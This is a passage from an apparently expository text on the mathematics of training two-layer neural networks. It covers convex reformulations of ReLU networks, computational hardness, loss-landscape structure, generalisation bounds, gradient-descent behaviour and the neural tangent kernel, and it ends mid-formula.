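Here $W$ has the $w_j$ as its rows. The function is linear in $M$, and the penalty $\|W\|^2$ equals the nuclear norm of $M$. So the problem is convex in $M$ for any convex loss, as it was for two linear layers.

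Du and Lee prove that if $k$ is at least the input dimension $d$, and the loss is convex and twice differentiable, then for any data set all local minima are global and all saddles are strict. In the proof, if $W$ has rank $d$, cancelling it from the equation that sets the gradient to zero leaves the optimality condition of the convex problem. If its rank is lower, the network effectively has a spare neuron, and the curvature along that neuron shows whether any new direction would reduce the loss. If none would, the solution is optimal.

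A narrower network is enough if $k(k+1)/2$ exceeds the number of examples $n$. For 10,000 examples, that means 141 neurons, however large $d$ is. Here Du and Lee have to add a tiny random quadratic term to the objective. With probability 1, this term makes every stationary point rank-deficient, so only the spare-neuron case remains. It changes the optimal value by an arbitrarily small amount.

They also show that if $\|W\|\le B$ and the inputs are Gaussian, the generalisation gap is with high probability at most a constant times $B^2\sqrt{d/n}$, once $n$ is at least $d\log d$. This bound does not depend on the number of neurons, so widening the network does not loosen it as long as the penalty keeps the norm within $B$. Unlike the stability bound for ridge regression, it holds for every network within the norm limit, whichever minimum the algorithm finds.

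The setting is narrow because people rarely use quadratic activations and because a network with output weights fixed at 1 can represent only nonnegative functions.

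## Two-layer ReLU networks rewritten as a convex problem

Training a two-layer linear network becomes a convex problem when it is written in terms of the product of the weight matrices. ReLU networks have no such product, but Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, constructed a convex problem with the same optimal value as penalised training of a two-layer ReLU network. Its solutions convert directly into optimal weights. The network must be wide enough for this to hold, and the convex problem can be far too large to write down.

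### From weights to a group lasso

The network computes $f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\max(0,w_j\cdot x)$, and training minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\frac\lambda2\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\|w_j\|^2+a_j^2\big).$$

The squared errors are summed here, so $\lambda$ is $n$ times as large as on the averaged scale used for ridge regression.

We first rescale each neuron without changing its output. As with two scalar factors, the L2 penalty is smallest when $\|w_j\|=|a_j|$, where the neuron contributes $\lambda|a_j|\|w_j\|$. We can therefore fix every $w_j$ at length 1, let $a_j$ set the neuron's scale, and replace the L2 penalty with $\lambda\sum_j|a_j|$, an L1 penalty on the output weights. This would be an ordinary lasso if the directions of the $w_j$ were also fixed, but training still has to choose them.

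On the training data, though, a neuron can have only finitely many on/off patterns. It is on at $x_i$ if $w\cdot x_i\ge0$ and off otherwise. The hyperplane perpendicular to $x_i$ therefore divides the space of possible $w$ in two. Together the $n$ hyperplanes divide the space into $P$ cones, and all the neurons in one cone have the same pattern. Let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each data point where pattern $i$ is on and a 0 elsewhere. For any $w$ in cone $i$, the neuron's outputs on the $n$ points are $D_iXw$, which is linear in $w$.

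Now combine each neuron's two sets of weights into the single vector $|a|w$. Two neurons with the same pattern and the same sign of $a$ can be merged by adding their vectors. The sum lies in the same cone, the outputs on the training data do not change, and by the triangle inequality the penalty does not grow. So each pattern needs at most one vector $v_i$ for positive output weights and one vector $u_i$ for negative ones, and the training problem becomes

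$$\min_{v_i,\,u_i}\ \frac12\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^P D_iX(v_i-u_i)-y\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^P\big(\|v_i\|+\|u_i\|\big),$$

where $v_i$ and $u_i$ must stay in cone $i$. That constraint is a set of linear inequalities, $(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge0$ and the same for $u_i$. Everything in the problem is convex. Statisticians call a penalty of this kind, a sum of norms that are not squared, a group lasso.

Pilanci and Ergen proved that the two problems have the same optimal value whenever the width $m$ is at least $m^*$, the smallest number of nonzero vectors in any solution of the convex problem. To recover a network from a solution, each nonzero $v_i$ becomes a neuron with $w=v_i/\sqrt{\|v_i\|}$ and $a=\sqrt{\|v_i\|}$, and each nonzero $u_i$ becomes a neuron with $w=u_i/\sqrt{\|u_i\|}$ and $a=-\sqrt{\|u_i\|}$. The result extends to any convex loss.

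The threshold $m^*$ is at most $n+1$ because the fitted values form a point in $n$-dimensional space, and by Carathéodory's theorem any weighted average of points in that space is also a weighted average of at most $n+1$ of those points. A network with fewer than $m^*$ neurons cannot reach the convex optimum.

In a one-dimensional example with no bias, the target is 3 at $x=1$ and 0.5 at $x=-1$. There are two activation patterns, because a neuron with $w>0$ is active only at the first point and one with $w<0$ only at the second. The convex problem therefore splits into two scalar problems. The solution to each is the target minus $\lambda$, or zero if that difference is negative. At $\lambda=1$ the fitted values are 2 and 0, and one neuron with $w=a=\sqrt2$ is enough. At $\lambda=0.1$ they are 2.9 and 0.4, and the network needs two neurons.

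### Selection in place of smooth shrinkage

Where ridge regression only shrinks coefficients, the group penalty sets whole vectors to zero. Its effect is easiest to see in the optimality condition. Let $e_i$ be the error $y_i-f(x_i)$ at an optimum. Then for every vector $u$ of length 1,

$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n e_i\max(0,u\cdot x_i)\Big|\le\lambda,$$

and a neuron can be nonzero only if its direction reaches $\lambda$ exactly. The left side measures how well a new neuron in direction $u$ would match the remaining errors, so the optimal network uses only the directions that match them best. If no direction exceeds $\lambda$ even when $e=y$, the best network outputs zero. In the example this happens at $\lambda=3$.

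The penalty selects neuron directions but does not necessarily make the weights sparse. Splitting a neuron into several smaller copies can leave both the function and the penalty unchanged, so a very wide optimal network may have no zero weights. Wang and Lin (2021), in *Nonasymptotic theory for two-layer neural networks*, prove that at any width, optimal neurons in the interior of the same cone and with the same output sign must point in the same direction, because merging neurons that point in different directions would lower the penalty.

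The rewriting loses strong convexity. Squared norms curve upwards in every direction, whereas $\|v_i\|$ grows linearly along the direction of $v_i$ and adds no curvature there. The data-fitting term cannot in general supply the missing curvature, because there are $2dP$ variables and only $n$ fitted values. Ridge regression's proofs of a unique solution and a geometric rate of convergence therefore no longer apply. Every local minimum of the convex problem is still global, and a standard convex solver will find one if the problem fits in memory.

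### How many patterns there are

If the data matrix has rank $r$, the number of patterns satisfies

$$P\le2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k},$$

with equality for data in general position. Ten points in two dimensions give 20 patterns. A hundred points in ten dimensions give about 3.8 trillion, and the convex problem then has about 77 trillion variables.

Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time of an interior-point solver by a constant times $d^3r^3(n/r)^{3r}$. For a fixed rank $r$, this is polynomial in the number of examples $n$, but the exponent grows with $r$. Doubling $n$ multiplies the bound by 64 when $r=2$ and by about a billion when $r=10$.

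Convolutional networks apply the same small filter to many patches of an image. Ergen and Pilanci (2020), in *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures*, show that for a two-layer convolutional network the exponent therefore depends on the size of the filter, not the size of the image. For a 3-by-3 filter, the exponent is 9. The theorem again needs at most $n+1$ filters. Training in polynomial time is still not practical, however, because every patch now counts as a data point. For 100 single-channel images with 900 patches each, the bound on the number of patterns is about $2\times10^{35}$.

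### Why no fast exact method is likely

The difficulty of training an unpenalised network depends heavily on its width. Boob, Dey and Lan (2018), in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that fits the data exactly if the first layer is wide enough. Pilanci and Ergen cite the same work for the result that training just two neurons is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove P = NP. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) shows that when the number of neurons is limited, training can be hard even on low-dimensional data. Fitting the data is easy with a wide network, but these results do not settle how hard it is to do so with the lowest L2 penalty.

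Wang and Pilanci (2023) prove in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* that this too is NP-hard, even if the objective may be up to about 0.6% above the optimum. The result covers minimising the hinge loss with an L2 penalty, and finding the network with the smallest penalty that classifies every point with a fixed margin.

The proof uses the optimality condition above. Checking it requires finding the direction $u$ that best matches the errors. When all the errors are nonnegative, as they are when every label is 1, the best match equals the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of the data points, each weighted by its error. Choosing that subset is a form of Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest total weight. Max-Cut is NP-hard to approximate closely, and so is the training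 problem. Even confirming that a given network is optimal can therefore be difficult.

The problem is NP-hard in the worst case, but Wang and Pilanci also identify easier data sets. If inputs from the same class never have a negative inner product and inputs from different classes never have a positive one, two neurons are enough and the problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time. If only the second condition holds, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm gets within about 25% of the optimum.

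Some sharper lower bounds relied on a conjecture that has since been refuted. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (Froese and Hertrich, 2021) proved that known brute-force methods are essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, that is, if 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, needs time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. The new algorithms do not train networks any faster, but they remove the argument that no method could beat brute force by much. They still take more than polynomial time, so they do not affect the NP-hardness results.

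### Sampling the patterns

A practical alternative is to solve the convex problem with a random subset of the patterns. Each pattern is sampled by drawing a random Gaussian vector $g$ and recording which data points satisfy $g\cdot x_i\ge0$. Any solution of the reduced problem still converts into a network, so its objective value is never below the true minimum. Pilanci and Ergen suggested this method and found that it could beat stochastic gradient descent on small problems, but they had no bound on the error.

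*Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) proves an approximation guarantee for random data. It assumes independent standard Gaussian inputs, a fixed ratio $c=n/d$ of at least 1, and a sufficiently large $d$. The method samples $m/2$ patterns, where $m$ is at least both $m^*$ and $320(\sqrt c+1)^2\log(n/\delta)$, and $\delta$ is a small failure probability. With high probability, the sampled problem's optimal value is at most $C\sqrt{\log 2n}$ times the true optimum, for some constant $C$. Solving the sampled problem takes time of order $d^3m^3$.

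The proof first drops the cone constraints and shows that a few random patterns then do nearly as well as the full set of patterns. It then restores the constraints by writing each solution vector as a difference of two vectors inside the cone. In a narrow cone, those two vectors can be much longer than their difference, which introduces the factor $\sqrt{\log 2n}$.

The guarantee is loose in both respects. At $n=300$ the factor is 2.5 before multiplying by $C$. In Kim and Pilanci's experiment with 300 points in ten dimensions, about 30 neurons were enough to bring the objective close to its best value, whereas their formula with $\delta=0.01$ requires about 140,000. None of this contradicts the hardness result, which concerns worst-case data and a much smaller error.

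### The set of optimal networks

For a strictly convex loss such as the squared error, all optimal solutions give the same fitted values on the training data. If two of them gave different values, their average in the convex problem would have a lower loss and no larger penalty. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, use this to describe the whole set of solutions. For each pattern and output sign, the vector can point in only one direction, so solutions differ only in the lengths of their vectors. The lengths must be nonnegative and reproduce the unique fitted values. These conditions are linear, and the set of solutions is a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. Ridge regression, by contrast, has only one solution.

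Their smallest example has two data points, $x=-\sqrt3$ and $x=\sqrt3$, both with target 1. Each neuron has a slope and a bias, and the penalty covers both. At $\lambda=0.1$ the optimal fitted value is 0.95 at each point, and there are two basic ways to achieve it:

- A single neuron with slope zero computes the constant 0.95. With its slope and bias scaled to length 1, it outputs 1 at both points.
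- Two neurons respond to one data point each. With the same scaling, each outputs 2 at its own point and 0 at the other.

The pair needs two neurons, each with half the output weight, so the penalty is $0.95\lambda$ either way. Both solutions, and any mixture of them, minimise the training objective, but the two differ away from the data. At $x=0$ the constant solution predicts 0.95 and the pair predicts 0.475, and at $x=10$ the pair predicts about 4.35.

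The width determines whether one can move between such solutions without leaving the set of optima. In the example, a network with one neuron has a single optimum, the constant. With two neurons, one can split the constant neuron in a continuum of ways, but no path of optima connects these splits to the pair. With a third neuron, one can fade one solution out while fading the other in, so the set becomes connected.

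Kim and colleagues prove that this staircase occurs in general, except when the best network outputs zero. Besides $m^*$, there is a second critical width, $M^*$, which is the largest number of neurons at a corner of the polytope. In the example, $m^*=1$ and $M^*=2$.

| Width | Set of optimal weights |
|---|---|
| $m^*$ | Finitely many isolated points |
| $m^*+1$ or more | Some optima form a continuum |
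| $M^*$ | At least one optimum is still isolated |
| $M^*+1$ or more | No isolated optima, and reordering the neurons of an optimum gives one connected to it |
| $\min(m^*+M^*,\,n+1)$ or more | All optima are connected |

With at least $n+1$ neurons, there is also a continuous path from any weights to any global minimiser along which the objective never rises. Such a path may begin with a long flat stretch. In the earlier example with targets 3 and 0.5, this happens if $\lambda=0.1$, every neuron has $w>0$, and the neurons together fit the first point optimally. Whatever the network's width, no small change to the weights then lowers the objective, because no neuron responds to $x=-1$. The path must first transfer all of one neuron's contribution to the others, which doesn't lower the objective, and then make that neuron's $w$ negative. The existence of such a path does not guarantee that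 gradient descent will follow it.

Ties like the one between the constant and the pair occur only at exact values. If the two inputs are $\pm z$, the constant has the lower objective when $z<\sqrt3$ and the pair does when $z>\sqrt3$. Kim and colleagues conjecture that the data sets with more than one optimal function have measure zero, but do not prove it. Even if they are right, the solution can jump. Moving the inputs from $\pm1.73$ to $\pm1.74$ changes the optimal prediction at $x=0$ from 0.95 to about 0.47. The stability bound for ridge regression relies on strong convexity to rule out such jumps, so it does not carry over.

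The minimum-norm solution left as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero need not be unique either, unlike in ridge regression. For every $n\ge2$, Kim and colleagues construct infinitely many one-dimensional data sets that each have infinitely many minimum-norm interpolators. In an example with five points, gradient descent on a ten-neuron network reached different minimum-norm interpolators.

Boursier and Flammarion proved in 2023 that adding a free skip connection, a linear term that the penalty ignores, restores uniqueness in one dimension if the biases are still penalised. This result does not extend to higher dimensions. Kim and colleagues give two-dimensional data sets that have several minimum-norm interpolators even with the skip connection.

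### A bound on test error

Wang and Lin prove a generalisation guarantee that holds even when the solution is not unique. Their regulariser is the scaled variation norm, $\sum_k|a_k|\|w_k\|$, where $w_k$ includes the bias. By the rescaling argument, every minimiser of the L2-penalised loss also minimises the loss with this regulariser, so the guarantee also covers the L2 penalty.

They assume that the targets equal $f^*(x)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, that the inputs lie in the unit ball, and that a two-layer network, possibly infinitely wide, can represent $f^*$ with a finite norm $\|f^*\|$ of the same type (leaving out the biases). For a suitable $\lambda$ and large enough $n$, the mean squared distance between the trained network and $f^*$ on new inputs is, with high probability, at most a constant times

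$$\|f^*\|^2\,m^{-(d+3)/d}+\big(\sigma^2+\|f^*\|^2\big)\min\left(\frac{md\log n}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}\right).$$

The first term is the error from approximating $f^*$ with only $m$ neurons, and it falls as the network gets wider. The second is the error from estimating the weights, which grows with $m$ until the width reaches about $\sqrt{n/(d\log n)}$ and then stops growing. For wide networks, a suitable $\lambda$ is of order $\sigma\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ when the training error is averaged over the samples.

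The estimation error stops growing with width because the number of activation patterns does not depend on width. In a group lasso, this error depends on the logarithm of the number of groups, which here correspond to the patterns. A hundred points in ten dimensions have 3.8 trillion patterns, which makes the exact convex problem infeasible to solve, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 29.

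Wang and Lin present the bound as an explanation of double descent. With $d=6$, $n=1{,}000$, $\|f^*\|^2=\sigma^2=1$ and the unknown constant set to 1, the bound is 0.44 at width 3, rises to 0.50 at width 5, then falls towards 0.41. But a peak in an upper bound does not prove that the error has one. The peak also comes too early for double descent, because a network with five neurons has only 40 weights here, far too few to fit 1,000 noisy examples.

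The bound for wide networks is the more useful part of the result. It holds for every global minimiser, even when different functions tie for the optimum. Its dependence on $n$ is nearly the best possible, since Wang and Lin show that no method can guarantee an error below order $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for all functions of finite norm. However, the constant depends on $d$, $\sigma$ and the size of $f^*$, and the theorem assumes training has found a global minimum.

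Ridge regression on fixed features cannot match this rate. Wang and Lin consider a network with fixed, random first-layer weights and an L2 penalty on the output weights only. The problem is then strongly convex and has all the guarantees of ridge regression. Yet for some functions of bounded norm, the expected error is at least of order $\min(m,n)^{-1/d}$, even with the best $\lambda$. In six dimensions, halving that lower bound takes 64 times as many examples and neurons, while halving the wide-network bound for the fully trained network takes about four times as many examples, ignoring the logarithm.

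## Gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks

In practice, people train two-layer ReLU networks by gradient descent on the weights, not by solving the convex problem. The convex problem has variables for every activation pattern that the data allow. A network of width $m$ starts with at most $m$ of those patterns, chosen at random, and gains others only if its neurons' weight vectors rotate far enough during training. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient descent needs exponentially many neurons to reach the global minimum of the penalised loss on some data sets, and that on others it fails at any width if the initial weights are small.

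### Activation cones

A neuron's type is its activation pattern together with the sign of its output weight $a_j$. An activation cone is the set of weights for which the $m$ neurons have a given list of types. If the data allow $P$ activation patterns, there are $q=2P$ types, because each pattern can occur with either sign. Ten points in two dimensions allow 40 types, and so $40^m$ cones.

Once every neuron is balanced, the penalised loss within a cone is convex in the vectors $a_jw_j$, as in the convex problem. Descent within the cone therefore cannot get stuck above the lowest value on the cone and its boundary. The lowest point may be a global minimum of the whole loss or a spurious local minimum. It may also lie on the boundary with lower values on the other side, in which case gradient descent moves on to the next cone.

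### The width needed with a penalty

Boursier and colleagues prove that for any $\lambda>0$ and any small fraction $\varepsilon$, a width of

$$m\ge q\,\ln\frac{n+1}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the non-empty cones to contain a global minimum and no spurious one. Since $q$ is at most of order $\min(n^d,2^n)$, so is the width, up to the logarithm.

The proof uses the fact that some optimal network has at most $n+1$ nonzero neurons, all of different types. If a cone's list of types includes all of these neurons' types, then the cone or its boundary contains that optimal network, with the spare neurons set to zero. The cone then has no spurious minimum, by convexity.

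The last step is to count such cones. Picking a cone at random amounts to drawing $m$ types independently, with equal probabilities. Finding how many draws it takes to see $n+1$ particular types is the coupon collector's problem. A given type is missing from all $m$ draws with probability $(1-1/q)^m\le e^{-m/q}$, so the probability that any of the $n+1$ types is missing is at most $(n+1)e^{-m/q}$. This is at most $\varepsilon$ at the stated width.

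With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the formula gives 216 neurons for ten points in two dimensions and about 58 trillion for 100 points in ten dimensions. An optimal network often needs far fewer than $n+1$ neurons, but that reduces only the logarithm in the formula.

Under the theorem, spurious minima are rare but still possible. The workshop version, *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay*, calls the landscape "benign", meaning free of spurious minima, but the 2026 journal version calls it "favorable".

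To test the threshold, Boursier and colleagues used Gaussian inputs, $\lambda=0.01$, and labels from a "teacher" network with ten neurons. At each width they drew 100 random cones and minimised the loss in each with a convex solver, and they repeated this on five data sets. Few cones contained a global minimum at small widths, but almost all did once the width passed $q$. The share with a spurious minimum was fairly small below $q$, reaching about 10%, and close to zero beyond it. Most cones at moderate widths therefore have neither kind of minimum, so counting cones is not enough to determine where gradient descent ends up.

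The theorem also does not account for the size of the cones, although a random initialisation is more likely to land in a large one. When the same team picked cones by drawing Gaussian weights, the results were similar, and some data sets looked favourable at smaller widths. With many more examples, spurious minima almost disappeared even in narrow networks. They suspect this is because a small teacher produced the labels without noise. If so, the necessary width should depend on the teacher's size.

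### Why the unpenalised problem is easier

Without a penalty, a much narrower network is enough. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the $n$ outputs with respect to the weights. At a stationary point, the vector of errors $e$ satisfies $J^\top e=0$, so if $J$ has rank $n$, then $e=0$ and the network fits the data exactly. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) proves that $J$ has rank $n$ for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of activation patterns once $m$ is at least $n/d$ and at least a constant times $\log(n/(\varepsilon d))$. For 100 points in ten dimensions, $n/d$ is 10. The result covers points where the loss is differentiable and no output weight is zero.

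With a penalty, the equation for a stationary point becomes

$$J^\top e=n\lambda\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the vector of all weights. A Jacobian of full rank no longer forces the errors to zero, and it does not determine whether the weights have the smallest possible norm.

The two counts are not quite comparable. Karhadkar and colleagues count every table of on/off patterns, including those that no weights can produce, which are the majority when $n$ is much larger than $d$. Their results for non-empty regions cover inputs with at least $n$ dimensions and inputs with one dimension. In the one-dimensional case, a width of $2n\ln(n/\varepsilon)$ is enough. Their proof that most regions contain a global minimum covers only one-dimensional inputs.

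Another of their results avoids the counting problem. If the data points are sufficiently separated, Gaussian random weights give a full-rank Jacobian with high probability at a width that again grows like $n/d$. In their experiments, with 100 random initialisations per setting, the necessary width grew linearly with $n$, and more slowly when $d$ was larger. The two problems therefore do differ, although the difference is hard to quantify exactly.

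Boursier and colleagues argue that an L2 penalty makes the search for a solution harder because it leaves fewer solutions to find. A wide network can interpolate the data with a huge variety of weights, but few of them have the least norm, and even a tiny penalty singles out those few. In ridge regression, by contrast, a penalty only makes the search easier.

*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) measures how much an ℓ2 penalty shrinks the set of global minimisers for networks with one-dimensional inputs and no biases. A network with $m$ neurons has $2m$ weights, and the set of global minimisers has dimension $2m-2$ without the penalty and $m-2$ with it, once the network is wide enough. For 100 neurons, the penalty reduces the dimension from 198 to 98.

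The number of lost dimensions overstates the difficulty because they come from requiring $|a_j|=\|w_j\|$ for every neuron, which gradient descent with small steps achieves by itself. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin et al., 2026) shows that the difference $a_j^2-\|w_j\|^2$ shrinks exponentially under the penalty, whatever the data. It is harder to ensure that the network has neurons of the right types. With one-dimensional inputs and no biases, there are only four types, so even a modestly sized, randomly initialised network almost certainly has them all.

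### Orthogonal data

Boursier and colleagues show that the exponential width is necessary when the inputs are orthogonal, so it is not just an artefact of the proof. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

If neuron $j$ is inactive on example $x_k$, its gradient contains no term from $x_k$. The terms from the other examples do not change $w_j\cdot x_k$, because those examples are orthogonal to $x_k$. Only weight decay changes $w_j\cdot x_k$, and it shrinks the value towards zero without changing its sign, so the neuron stays inactive on $x_k$. A similar argument shows that a neuron that is active on $x_k$ at the start stays active. Every neuron therefore keeps its initial activation pattern throughout training.

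A global minimum, on the other hand, needs one neuron that responds to every example with a positive label and another that responds to every example with a negative label (provided $\lambda$ is not so large that the best network outputs zero on one of the two groups). This is because sharing a neuron reduces the sum of squared weights. To output 1 on each of 20 orthogonal inputs of length 1, a single neuron needs a sum of $2\sqrt{20}\approx8.9$, while 20 separate neurons need 40.

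Let $n^*$ be the larger of the numbers of positive and negative labels. A neuron with a random direction responds to all $n^*$ examples with probability $2^{-n^*}$, so the chance that at least one of $m$ neurons does is at most $m/2^{n^*}$. Gradient flow therefore misses the global minimum with probability at least

$$1-\frac{m}{2^{n^*}}.$$

With $n^*=20$ and $m=1{,}000$, the fraction is $1{,}000/1{,}048{,}576$, or about 0.00095. A network with 1,000 neurons therefore misses the optimum more than 99.9% of the time, on a data set with at most 40 nonzero labels. The bound allows a 50% chance of success only above about 524,000 neurons, and each additional example with the more common label doubles that number.

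The result holds at every initialisation scale, as long as the initial directions are uniformly random. It concerns the norm of the solution, not how well it fits the data. Boursier and colleagues cite a proof by Dana, Bach and Pillaud-Vivien (2025) that a width of order $\log n$ is enough for unpenalised gradient flow to interpolate orthogonal data.

The cone experiments also gave different results for orthogonal and Gaussian data. With orthogonal data, almost every cone contained either a global minimum or a spurious minimum, so there was rarely a path to a better cone.

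### Small initial weights

Boursier and colleagues construct data sets on which gradient flow from small initial weights fails to reach the global minimum at any width of 2 or more, so even a very wide network can fail. The inputs are $d\ge3$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, each close to a prescribed direction, and every label is the inner product of the input with a fixed unit vector $v_\star$. All the labels are positive, so a single ReLU neuron along $v_\star$ fits them exactly. The failure persists when the inputs vary within small regions around the prescribed directions.

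A single neuron does not give the smallest penalty, though. Subtracting a vector of small length $\zeta$, chosen so that only the output on the second example changes, shortens the neuron by about $0.58\zeta$. In a linear model, restoring that output with a new vector orthogonal to the other examples would take length $\zeta$ again. In a ReLU network, the new neuron can have a negative input on the third example, because the ReLU turns it into zero. With the inputs exactly at the prescribed directions, the new neuron then needs length only $8\zeta/17$, or about $0.47\zeta$. The two neurons together therefore give the same outputs on the training data with a smaller penalty.

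If the initial scale $\alpha$ is small enough, and $\lambda$ is small enough relative to $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1-(3/4)^m$ gradient flow does not find this pair, and every surviving neuron ends up pointing in the same direction. This bound is 44% for $m=2$ neurons and 94% for $m=10$. The proof follows training through three phases.

1. While the weights are tiny, the network outputs almost nothing, so the errors are roughly equal to the labels. Neurons with a positive output weight that respond to at least one example turn towards the average of the inputs weighted by their labels. The other neurons stop responding to any example, and from then on weight decay shrinks them.
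2. The aligned neurons grow and turn together until their combined vector is close to $v_\star$. This happens too fast for weight decay to have much effect.
3. Near $v_\star$, the penalty and the data come into balance. The neurons converge to exactly the same direction, and the inactive ones shrink to zero. A local Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality proves convergence at a geometric rate. Its constant is proportional to $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is small, so the guaranteed rate is slow for a weak penalty, as in ridge regression.

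In a wide network, the end point is usually a saddle, because a neuron that has shrunk to zero could serve as the second member of the pair with lower regularised loss. Gradient flow cannot use this neuron to leave the saddle, because the neuron is inactive on every example and so gets no gradient from the data.

### Initialisation scale in experiments

Boursier and colleagues trained networks of 100 neurons on such data with $d=5$ and $\lambda=10^{-5}$, varying only the initial scale. They tracked the effective rank of the first-layer weights, a continuous measure of how many independent directions the weights span.

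With a large initial scale, the network fitted the data after about 1,000 epochs, while the effective rank was still at its initial value of 5. The effective rank fell towards the rank of the minimum-norm solution only after about 10 million epochs. With a small initial scale, the effective rank fell sharply within the first 1,000 epochs and dropped a little further much later.

All the runs fitted the data almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of around $10^{-8}$, but they reached different solutions. The global minimum always had neurons in three distinct directions. Networks with large initial weights ended with all three, and those with small initial weights ended with one. At an initialisation scale of 1/16, three of five runs ended with three directions and the others with two. At 1/64, three runs ended with one direction and the others with two. The sum of squared weights was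 clearly lower at large scales than at small ones, where it was close to 2, the value for the teacher neuron alone.

Large initial weights seem to help because the network fits the data before its neurons change direction much. Their directions are still nearly random when the penalty takes over, in a slow phase covered in a later section. Boursier and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that the network then settles in a nearby minimum, and that this minimum is probably global if most cones contain a global minimum.

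Xu and colleagues analyse the slow phase for one-dimensional inputs. The penalty keeps the errors slightly above zero, and each neuron turns towards a direction in which its output best matches the errors, so the neurons gather in a few directions. Once their sizes settle, the match in each of these directions equals the limit set by the convex problem's optimality condition. That condition also requires the match in every other direction to stay within the limit, but training does not enforce this where there are no neurons. The paper does not show that the neurons gather in the target function's directions, and in some of its experiments they ended up in more directions than the target has.

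### How much a missed minimum matters

Boursier and colleagues do not regard the suboptimal networks as failures. The single-direction network has a larger norm than the global minimum, but it is simpler and may generalise well. In their example, if the teacher neuron is the true function, the single-direction network predicts better than the lower-norm pair because it nearly recovers that function, whereas the pair matches it only on the training data.

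The optimum is also undesirable when the penalty is very strong. Eshima and Yamada trained a network of width 1,024, with its output divided by 1,024, to predict the resistance of yacht hulls. When the decay coefficient exceeded 1/1,024, stochastic gradient descent shrank all the weights to zero, as their theory of the global minimum suggests. AdamW, the version of Adam with separate weight decay, did not, and neither did Adam with an ordinary L2 penalty in a network of width 128. Eshima and Yamada do not explain why the optimisers differ.

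It is an open question how far above the minimum norm gradient descent ends up. Boursier and colleagues conjecture that at realistic widths the norm is often only slightly too large. The orthogonal example makes this plausible. Among 1,000 random neurons, about 500 have positive output weights, and about ten of those respond to at least 15 of the 20 positive examples. If the fit were divided evenly among neurons that each respond to 15 examples, the sum of squared weights would be $40/\sqrt{15}\approx10.3$, which is 15% above the minimum of 8.9. This calculation does not show whether gradient descent finds such a combination.

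Kim and Pilanci prove a bound for Gaussian inputs, with $n/d$ fixed and both $d$ and the width sufficiently large. They assume that fewer than half of the randomly chosen initial activation patterns change during training. In their experiments, gradient descent met this condition on random data and on handwritten digits. A stationary point is then a global minimum of the convex problem restricted to the network's patterns. Because most of those patterns are still random, the guarantee for randomly sampled patterns applies, and the penalised loss is at most $C\sqrt{\log 2n}$ times its global minimum.

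The bound does not cover training from small initial weights, where the neurons all turn towards the same few directions. It is also very loose, because the constants in the proof multiply to more than 2,000.

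## Infinitely wide networks

As a network's width $m$ grows to infinity, gradient descent on its weights can become convex optimisation in two ways, depending on how the network scales the sum of its $m$ neurons. If it divides the sum by $\sqrt m$, the weights barely move during training and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. If it divides by $m$, the neurons move a lot, but a loss that is convex in the network's output is also convex in the distribution of neurons.

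### The neural tangent kernel

Near the initial weights $\theta_0$, a network's output is roughly linear in its weights:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\phi(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),\qquad \phi(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\phi(x)$ acts as a fixed list of features, one for each weight. Training depends on these features only through their inner products $K(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named this function the neural tangent kernel in 2018. They showed that in the infinite-width limit the kernel does not depend on the random initial weights and stays constant during unpenalised training.

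A small example shows why the approximation improves with width. Suppose a network with $m$ neurons has output $f=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_r a_rb_r$, its weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and it has one training example with target 1. The kernel is the squared length of the gradient, $\frac1m\sum_r(a_r^2+b_r^2)$, which is about 2. Raising the output by 1 therefore requires moving the weights a distance of about $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ at any width. The initial weight vector has length about $\sqrt{2m}$, or 141 for 10,000 neurons, so the weights move by about 0.5% of their initial length.

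### Penalising the distance from the initial weights

The unknown in the linearised model is $\theta-\theta_0$, so the penalty that reproduces ridge regression is $\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, proposed this penalty for data with wrong labels. If the initial output is near zero and the squared errors are summed, gradient descent on the linearised model converges at a geometric rate to

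$$f(x)=K(x,X)\,\big(K(X,X)+\lambda I\big)^{-1}y,$$

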